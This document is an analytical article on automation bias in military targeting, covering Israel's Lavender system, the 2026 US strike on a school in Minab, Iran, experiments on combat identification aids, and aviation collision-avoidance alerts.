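Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the 100 are women, checking that each target is male removes 50 names and raises the share of correct names from 90 to about 95 percent. That assumption is optimistic because the software learned from men's records and would probably mark mostly men. If only 10 of the 100 are women, the share rises to about 91 percent. If the staff had already excluded women from their sample, the check adds nothing to the 90 percent.

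The last two rows concern the attack rather than the identification. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man returned home. Sources told Abraham that hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and that the army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left. They said the army at one stage allowed strikes on junior suspects that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. None of those deaths count as errors in the 10 percent rate if the suspect was affiliated with Hamas.

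Short checks saved a great deal of labour. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or about 21 hours for each of ten officers. At ten minutes a name, the same officers would need about two months of ten-hour days. Officers described constant pressure to supply more targets, and longer checks would have slowed that supply.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes such hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue. Officers may also simply have been following procedure, since the army reportedly asked them to check only the target's sex. Training them to be more sceptical of the software would have achieved little without the time and evidence to act on their doubts.

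### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the main claims in a long statement to the Guardian. According to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the IDF called some of the claims "baseless" and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the IDF's additional restrictions.

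The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the IDF's statement that Lavender was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also said that it individually assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, does not carry out strikes when that harm would be excessive, and chooses munitions to limit the harm. It rejected outright the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

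The IDF's account of Lavender and that of the anonymous sources agree only in part. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) notes that the IDF did not deny the system's existence. A few days after the first articles, UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, had defended its use for collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets. The scores, the list of 37,000, the sample, the 20-second checks and the permitted civilian deaths all rest on anonymous sources. Accounts from six people with direct experience are stronger evidence than an account from one, but they cannot establish how every unit worked. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own practice.

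One piece of public evidence conflicts with the denial. In April 2024, the Guardian reported on a talk that an officer of Unit 8200 had given the year before. He said that the unit had used machine learning in Gaza in 2021 to find people who resembled a few known members of a group, and that people, not software, made the decisions. The talk supports the claim that Israel used software to predict membership, but it is not evidence of how carefully officers reviewed the predictions in 2023.

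The IDF could settle much of the dispute about review by releasing its records of how long officers kept each file open, what they consulted and how many names they rejected. A rejection rate near zero would support the sources, while a substantial rate, with reasons recorded, would support the IDF's account of independent examinations.

### A school that a database listed as a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

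Other counts differ. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The two figures of 168 may come from the same Iranian count, reported once as all the dead and once as the children alone. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that the US government had not confirmed any toll.

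Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By 2016, a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance. According to Just Security, the site also lost its watchtowers in those years and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports field and blue and pink paint on its walls. The school had also been on the internet for years.

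The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's target data, still coded the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that code to produce coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence. The missiles hit the building the officers had chosen, so more accurate missile guidance could not have prevented the mistake.

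### The 2019 note and the reviews that followed

At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier report on the investigation, people reviewed the building several times afterwards and nobody updated the record.

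The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years late. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. The problem predates the Iran war. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

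According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence went up and two or three years after the school gained its own entrance. Someone looking for the change could have seen it in an image of that age. Newer images would have helped only if a reviewer had asked whether the building was still military, not just whether it was still there.

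US doctrine allows a record of this kind to be questioned through target vetting, an optional step that examines the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

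Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Former officers told Albergotti that a reviewer who did not compare new photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. The routine review was therefore unlikely to lead to a request for the software comparison.

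A civilian harm team could also have caught the error. Such teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it, so they examine evidence that a military target file may leave out. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided not to involve that team in planning. The officials could not say whether its review would have raised questions about the site.

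### Warnings that commanders set aside

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old information needed rechecking, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Three anonymous sources said that commanders had set such alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Two of them said that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News.

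Much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was reportedly more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached all the fixed ones. This order makes sense for locating targets that move, such as missile launchers, but less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same.

Commanders may have overridden the age-based alerts because few of them pointed to a wrong target. Suppose a list contains 1,000 fixed targets, the system flags 600 records as out of date, and 6 of those 600 buildings are no longer military. Only one alert in 100 then points to a wrong target, and a commander who ignores an alert will usually face no consequence. At half an hour each, checking all 600 would take 300 hours, or one ten-hour day for 30 analysts. The real numbers are not public, but if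 they were similar, checking would have taken little work compared with the harm from six wrong strikes.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier wars, but Maven Smart System cut much of that work to several minutes. That figure covers only the preparation of lists, and no published account gives the time a reviewer spent on the school.

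### The dispute over the part AI played

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March, asking how much the military had used AI in the strikes and whether Maven had helped select the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts instead. They thought the compound had probably been on a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify moving or unknown targets. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause. Its report included a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that people make the final decisions about what to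 strike.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and even an internet search could have revealed the school. The information was available, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the argument is about software that somebody could have built and used for that purpose, and the version of Maven that Central Command had did not prevent the strike.

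The accounts from September don't fully support either side. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that planners had entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but they did not know where that expectation came from. The original misidentification was therefore a human error, but misplaced trust in the software may have helped it go uncorrected.

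Those staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, when the software may never have checked it. The commanders in CNN's account overrode warnings that did appear. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or went to different people. Advice to trust software more, or to trust it less, would have corrected only one of the two mistakes.

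Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises. Even when a contract assigns responsibility for checking the data, the people in the planning room may not know who has it.

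After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have also proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would add evidence from outside the military database. A program that only rechecked the old record would have had little chance of finding the school. Nobody has published how many flags the new functions raise, how many are correct, or how often reviewers dismiss them.

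### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Within days of the strike, two US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had reached that conclusion and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command.

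Members of Congress say that this general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but its leaders had not ordered the third, a standard in-depth intelligence review. In a letter to Hegseth the same month, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked about the preselected lists and expressed alarm that a school had appeared among "verified targets".

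In September the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described the investigation as nearly complete. They blamed accumulated smaller decisions and missed opportunities. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

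In the most recent published findings, from mid-September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab school strike was a war crime. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission also concluded that the US had not done all it could to check the building's status before attacking, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission called the attack indiscriminate, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

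Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission's finding and CNN's report of ignored alerts strengthen that argument. The Pentagon's records would still be needed to establish who saw the alerts, what they knew about this building and how much time they had.

### Several reviews of the same record

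Suppose four reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a military building has become a school. If they work from separate evidence, all four will miss the change about 6 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same old file, and it shows no sign of the school, none of them can catch the error from it.

Lavender's reviewers had a similar problem. With more time, an officer could have noticed a mistaken name or an obviously weak connection. But if the screen showed only the surveillance data behind the score, the officer could not have learned from it that a man had bought a second-hand phone from a militant. That would have required another kind of source, such as an informant or a recording of the man talking about his work.

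In Minab, other sources were available before the strike. Commercial satellite images showed the fence and the painted walls, the school appeared online, and an American analyst had recorded the change seven years earlier, but the people who approved the target were using a different database.

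## Experiments on soldiers and civilians using identification aids

In an experiment, researchers choose which of the machine's identifications are wrong, so they can count how many of the wrong ones people accept. Nobody outside the military can count how many wrong identifications reviewers caught before the strikes in Gaza and Minab. Since 2001, researchers have tested students, soldiers, officer cadets and about 9,000 members of the public on simulated combat identification, the task of deciding whether a person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral.

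The results depend a good deal on the participants. On the same aircraft recognition test, young civilians followed wrong advice from an AI program about 18 percent of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so about 8 percent of the time. In another experiment, people shot more of their own side when a map of friendly positions ran ten seconds late, even if they knew about the delay. The effect of time pressure is less certain because none of these experiments varied the time limit alone.

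### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked either alone or with an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The experiment measured misuse (relying on an aid too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with rates of 27 percent and 13 percent.

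Those rates presumably mean that students accepted 27 percent of the aid's wrong answers and rejected 13 percent of its right ones. The table applies both rates to all 226 slides, which also assumes that the rates were the same for each version of the aid.

| Aid is right | Errors from accepting a wrong answer | Errors from rejecting a right answer | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 6 | 26 | 86% |
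| 75% | 15 | 22 | 84% |
| 60% | 24 | 18 | 81% |

A student would make 42 mistakes with the worst aid, which would make 90 alone, and 32 with the best aid, which would make only 23 alone. With the best aid, most of the student's mistakes would come from rejecting right answers, even though the student is twice as likely to accept a wrong answer (misuse) as to reject a right one (disuse), because an accurate aid gives few wrong answers. A commander who heard only that misuse was more likely might tell reviewers to be more sceptical and end up with more errors.

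Some of the errors counted as misuse would have happened without the aid, because the student would have missed the same hidden soldier that the aid missed. The task also differs from the one that prompted the research, because students had to decide whether a soldier was present, not which side he was on.

### What "unknown" means

The devices that prompted Dzindolet's experiment are versions of IFF for ground forces. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes one for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System. It sends a query when a gunner uses the laser rangefinder. If a friendly vehicle answers, a light comes on in the gunner's sight; otherwise, a recorded voice says the target is "unknown". The exchange takes less than a second and works between ground vehicles up to 5.5 kilometres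 apart.

Enemies, civilians, and friends whose transponders are broken or missing all give no answer, so a soldier who queries them gets the same "unknown" result. Suppose a soldier queries 100 enemies and 100 friends, and 20 of the friends' transponders fail. The soldier gets 120 "unknown" results, 83 percent of them from enemies. If the soldier also queries 100 civilians, there are 220 "unknown" results and the enemies' share falls to 45 percent, although the equipment works equally well in both cases. A manufacturer that knows how often its transponders fail therefore still cannot state how often "unknown" will mean "enemy" in a particular town.

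This ambiguity makes reliance harder to measure. An "unknown" reply does not recommend shooting, so an experimenter cannot simply count how often people follow it. Researchers studying a simulated rifle-mounted system instead tried measuring reliance through response bias, another name for the criterion. A soldier who takes "unknown" as strong evidence of an enemy will shoot on weaker visual evidence after that reply.

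The best cutoff depends on the odds. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, a soldier with no civilians nearby should shoot after an "unknown" reply even when the visual evidence favours a friend by nearly 5 to 1. With civilians present, the soldier should shoot only if the evidence favours an enemy by at least 1.2 to 1. A soldier who uses the same cutoff in both places relies on the reply too little in the first or too much in the second. Soldiers seldom learn afterwards who each "unknown" person was, so they can hardly work out these odds from experience and need someone to give them an estimate.

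### Twelve soldiers with live ammunition

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a combat identification system mounted on an M16 rifle with 12 US military police soldiers. In live-fire scenarios, the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and had to decide under time pressure whether to shoot at targets that could be friendly or enemy. The system worked either perfectly or 60 percent of the time.

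As Kogler expected, visibility and reliability both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Reliability had the stronger effect. The published test statistics imply that reliability accounts for about 78 percent of the variation in friendly targets shot, and visibility for about 43 percent, when variation due to other factors is excluded in each case. The percentages add up to more than 100 because they have different baselines. The statistics also imply a third reliability condition, probably one without the system, so the 78 percent may partly reflect the difference between having an aid and having none.

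Neither factor significantly changed how many enemies the soldiers missed, though a test with 12 people could easily overlook a moderate effect. The system also caused no practical increase in reaction time, so a reliable aid apparently reduced friendly fire without slowing the soldiers. But a device that is right 60 percent of the time is little better than chance, so Kogler's experiment does not show what happens when an aid is right 90 or 95 percent of the time and a soldier has better reason to stop checking.

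### A map that runs ten seconds late

Bryant and Smith, at Canada's defence research agency, compared two kinds of aid in a modified version of the video game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Their 24 volunteers were agency employees, students and people from local universities. Each volunteer guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies and spare friends as figures walked through one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, uniforms and way of walking, and in whether they were aiming their rifles. The volunteers played once without help, once with a light on the rifle that turned blue when they queried a friend, and once with a handheld map that marked friends as blue dots.

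Both aids increased the share of enemies the volunteers shot and reduced the share of friends they shot, with no significant difference between the aids. The volunteers leaned towards holding fire without an aid and towards shooting with the map.

In this game an unlit light always meant an enemy, because there were no civilians and every friend's device worked. The instructions also affected how people played. Volunteers in pilot tests had worried so much about shooting friends that the researchers added a story about an enemy plan to attack an orphanage. A different story might have produced different rates of friendly fire.

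The second experiment used only the map, again with 24 volunteers, though the researchers discarded one person's data. In the first round, the map showed friends' current positions. In the second, it lagged by ten seconds without the volunteers' knowledge. In the third, it still lagged, but the researchers told the volunteers about the delay. In the fourth, it was current again.

The volunteers shot more than 90 percent of the enemies in every round. They shot significantly more friends in both rounds with the delay, and the warning made no measurable difference. The rate of shooting friends returned to its original level in the last round, so tiredness does not explain the increase.

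A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a friend could come into view where the map showed no blue dot. The volunteers apparently took the missing dot as a sign of an enemy. To use the warning, they would have had to work out where each friend had moved since the last update while a possible attacker was walking past. However, everyone played the warned round straight after the unwarned one, so some may have kept a habit they had already formed. A warning from the start might have worked better.

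Ten seconds is a hard standard for real equipment to meet. Bryant and Smith write that such maps typically lag by several minutes, which may be too long when units are moving fast. The Canadian result suggests that telling the crew of the USS Gettysburg that their identification display was faulty might not have been enough.

People do become more careful when they can see the reason for doubt. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), 30 volunteers played ten rounds of a similar game without an aid, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In some rounds, two of the friends had one enemy feature, such as the wrong uniform or rifle, and the volunteers became much less ready to shoot. In others, two of the enemies had one friendly feature, and they became slightly readier to shoot. Their ability to tell the sides apart did not change significantly.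 The results of the two experiments may differ because a friend with an enemy rifle looks odd, whereas an old map looks just like a current one, but the experiments differ in other ways too.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

In later Canadian simulations, information about an aid's errors did change how people used it. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Justin Hollands of the defence agency described this work to Motherboard. Participants stood surrounded by screens and looked through a rifle sight that drew yellow boxes around some of the figures. The researchers told them beforehand how reliable the boxes were, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely the system was to mark a soldier or a civilian.

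Hollands reported that participants who knew which way the system was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whatever the bias. Both results show that participants used the system and their knowledge of its bias, but detecting more targets does not necessarily mean shooting fewer friendly soldiers. Participants who moved their cutoff in the direction of the system's bias could also have moved it too far.

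Jamieson concluded that designers need not make such a system perfect and could work on explaining its reliability instead. The late map is a problem for that view, because the volunteers knew exactly what was wrong with it. The difference may be that a percentage applies equally to every yellow box, so a user can give all the boxes a little more or less weight. A late map's errors affect moving figures, and the user must correct for each one separately.

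A percentage is also useful only if it is accurate where people use the system. The US Air Force's missile detector gave inflated confidence figures, so showing them to operators more clearly would have misled operators more.

### Aircraft recognition in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five untimed practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

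In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI program or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. In fact, they chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

Participants may have changed their answers for reasons other than automation bias. They had identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so most had good reason to take advice, and they did not know that the advice was no better than chance. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, while those with a perfect score changed about 18 percent.

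Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that participants' chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with their experience of AI. They measured experience with an index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. The chance was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent further up and 16 percent at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

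The top end of that curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index with a maximum of 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also counts all changes of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so it is stronger evidence that people with a lot of AI experience are harder to sway than that they can tell when they should change their answer.

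### West Point cadets on the same test

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?*, published a year later, compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed 8.3 percent of their answers to match it, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

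The real difference between cadets and civilians may be larger. The test has only two possible answers, so participants whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. If the practice scores are a fair guide to how often first answers were right, cadets who received wrong advice abandoned about 11 percent of their correct answers, and civilians 35 percent. The share of correct answers abandoned is the stricter measure of automation bias.

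| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to match wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 4.4 to 12.1% | 15.0 to 21.3% |
| Estimated share of correct answers overturned | 11% | 35% |

The study also reports that the two groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of the rounds analysed. It describes this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of software. The figure probably overstates the distrust. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count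 as rejecting correct advice. The researchers caution that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

The researchers suggest that the academy's training explains the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets study military decision-making and learn to work with AI. They also scored higher than the civilians on the index of AI background. But neither that index nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice once the statistical model controlled for group.

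Other differences between the groups could have contributed. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years earlier. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small course bonus. Students at ordinary American universities, tested in the same year as the cadets, would have been a better comparison group.

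The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to the young civilians. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is true, but it did not help the cadets here, because both kinds of adviser were right half the time and the cadets had no way of finding out. An officer with the same habit could be easier to mislead with a certificate from tests on the wrong terrain.

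### Advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants made simulated decisions about killing. They had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a visual task designed to leave them uncertain. When a robot adviser disagreed with them at random, they reversed their identifications. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike.

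Random disagreement contains no information, so following it can only move a person's accuracy closer to chance. Suppose someone identifies 70 percent of the figures correctly, and the robot disagrees half the time. If the person gives way in half of those disagreements, accuracy falls to 60 percent. Participants may have reasonably assumed that nobody would supply a robot that guessed, in which case their mistake was believing it competent. Holbrook and colleagues' robots disagreed at random, so the results don't show whether people would have given way more often to a better adviser.

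### What haste does

Even perfectly rational people could agree with a machine more often when their reviews are short, like those of the names on Lavender's list, because they gather less evidence of their own.

Suppose three quarters of a machine's reports are correct, and the reviewer considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. With enough time, the reviewer has a sensitivity (d') of 2 and, using the best possible cutoff, accepts 94 percent of the true reports and 33 percent of the false ones. If a shorter deadline halves d' to 1, the best cutoff shifts, and the reviewer accepts 95 percent of the true reports and 73 percent of the false ones.

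Haste might instead make people ignore an aid that takes time to consult. A soldier who must call up a map and find the right dot has more reason to skip it than one who sees a light in the sight. Kogler's rifle system caused no practical delay, so soldiers had little such reason to ignore it. The Canadian games don't settle the question either, because Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times. They could not separate the time volunteers took to notice a figure from the time they took to identify it.

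The most direct measurement of time pressure shows a small effect that is hard to interpret. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and 4.1 points more often after human advice than in the easier rounds. The harder rounds had a shorter time limit, but they also always came last and completely hid one feature of the aircraft, so participants may have followed advice more often because they could see less. Even if the time limit caused the increase, it made people more open to advice in general, not just to advice from machines, since the increase was no larger for the AI than for the human. The time limits also applied to the first identification, whereas a commander in a hurry shortens the check that comes after the machine's answer.

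Horowitz and Kahn did not try to measure the effect of time limits, because they thought earlier research in other fields had firmly established it. Experiments with flight crews and clinicians have examined the effect more closely, but these participants usually know their equipment and see the results of their decisions.

Haste can also cause mistakes when identification is easy. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) gave 13 adults with little firearms experience a mock laser gun and stationed them in a hallway. Every four seconds, a person stepped into a doorway about six metres away for roughly a second and a half. A cap worn forwards meant a friend and one worn backwards meant an enemy, and participants had no advice from a machine.

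Participants shot friends 33 percent of the time when 89 percent of the figures that appeared were enemies, but only 1 percent of the time when 11 percent were enemies. They also reacted 137 milliseconds faster when most figures were enemies. Their greater readiness to shoot did not reduce the share of enemies they missed, which was about 1 percent in both cases. The researchers attribute the errors to a failure to stop a movement that had become automatic.

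Participants who shot faster tended to shoot more friends, with a correlation of −0.64 between reaction time and error rate. With only 13 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.14 and −0.88. The result also compares naturally fast people with slower ones, so it does not show whether the slower ones would make more errors if a commander hurried them.

Someone reviewing an accurate machine's target reports is in a similar position to a participant in the hallway experiment, because nearly every report should be approved. The officer who described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession may have been acting more by reflex than by judgment. However, clicking on a screen takes more steps than pulling a trigger, and nobody has yet repeated the hallway experiment with target reports.

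### Would trained crews do better?

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The cadet study, which they co-wrote, is the best evidence against that assumption. With the same aircraft and the same kind of advice, the cadets recognised more aircraft than the civilians and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Civilian results may therefore exaggerate how easily a machine can mislead soldiers.

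The cadets were not yet trained crews, though, and like the civilians they had just learned to recognise these aircraft. None had spent years using a system that was nearly always right. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained on their own equipment and learned to trust it. Whether military experience protects people against a machine's errors seems to depend on what that experience taught them about the machine.

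Asking soldiers about AI is a poor substitute for testing how they use it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites surveys in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use and supervision. The West Point cadets were likewise more likely than the civilians to see benefits in AI, but less likely to consider it more accurate than people. Even so, wrong advice sometimes changed their answers.

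Simulations also leave out much of what goes wrong in war. Greitzer (2009) lists stress, lack of sleep, poor awareness of the situation, emotion and lack of training among the main causes of past friendly fire, and argues that training should prepare soldiers for the mistaken expectations these produce. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and each hallway shooting task lasted 12 minutes, and nobody was tired or afraid. However, real danger to a friend might make a soldier more careful than a student earning course credit.

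For these reasons, planners should not use an error rate from a simulation as an estimate for a real unit. In the hallway experiment, changing only the proportion of enemies raised the friendly fire rate from 1 to 33 percent. Comparisons within one experiment are safer to use, particularly when they depend more on equipment than on attitudes. For example, a map that updates late shows a friend in the wrong place, which would mislead a trained soldier too.

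The cadet study recommends repeating the test with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- or late-career officers. It also proposes experiments on whole teams, in which standing orders require people to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. Someone who resists bad advice in a survey might still follow it when a superior and the unit's procedures require it.

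## What aviation alerts show about false alarms and pilot response

When an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, pilots must follow it at once, even if it contradicts an air traffic controller, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025). European radar recordings suggest that pilots follow these instructions correctly only about half the time. Nearly all the instructions are also unnecessary, in the sense that the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Engineers therefore had to work out how much protection the system gives when many alerts are unnecessary and many pilots respond late, weakly or not at all.

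### How the alerts are triggered

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The software extends both flight paths at constant velocity and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers fall below set limits, it issues one of two alerts. A traffic alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory (RA), issued for more serious threats, is an instruction to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed.

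To choose the instruction, the software calculates the results of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, one chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they do not both climb or both descend. If the other aircraft's track is too uncertain, the software issues no RA.

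Older ground-proximity warning equipment measures the height above the ground directly below, so it cannot detect a cliff ahead. It warns if the aircraft is descending too fast for that height or if the ground is rising too quickly towards it. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a stored terrain map, so it depends on a correct position and a current map. The *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists out-of-date terrain databases as a safety issue and describes growing interference with satellite navigation.

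Both systems predict what will happen if the aircraft continue on their current paths, but usually something changes. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, 65 percent of the RAs were instructions to level off. These typically occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies at the next level. The pilot was probably going to level off anyway, but the software has no data on the pilot's intention. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish these unnecessary alarms from false alarms. In an unnecessary alarm, the software measures the situation correctly but the person sees no danger, while a false alarm has no threat behind it. Better sensors reduce only the false alarms.

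### Rare hazards and frequent alerts

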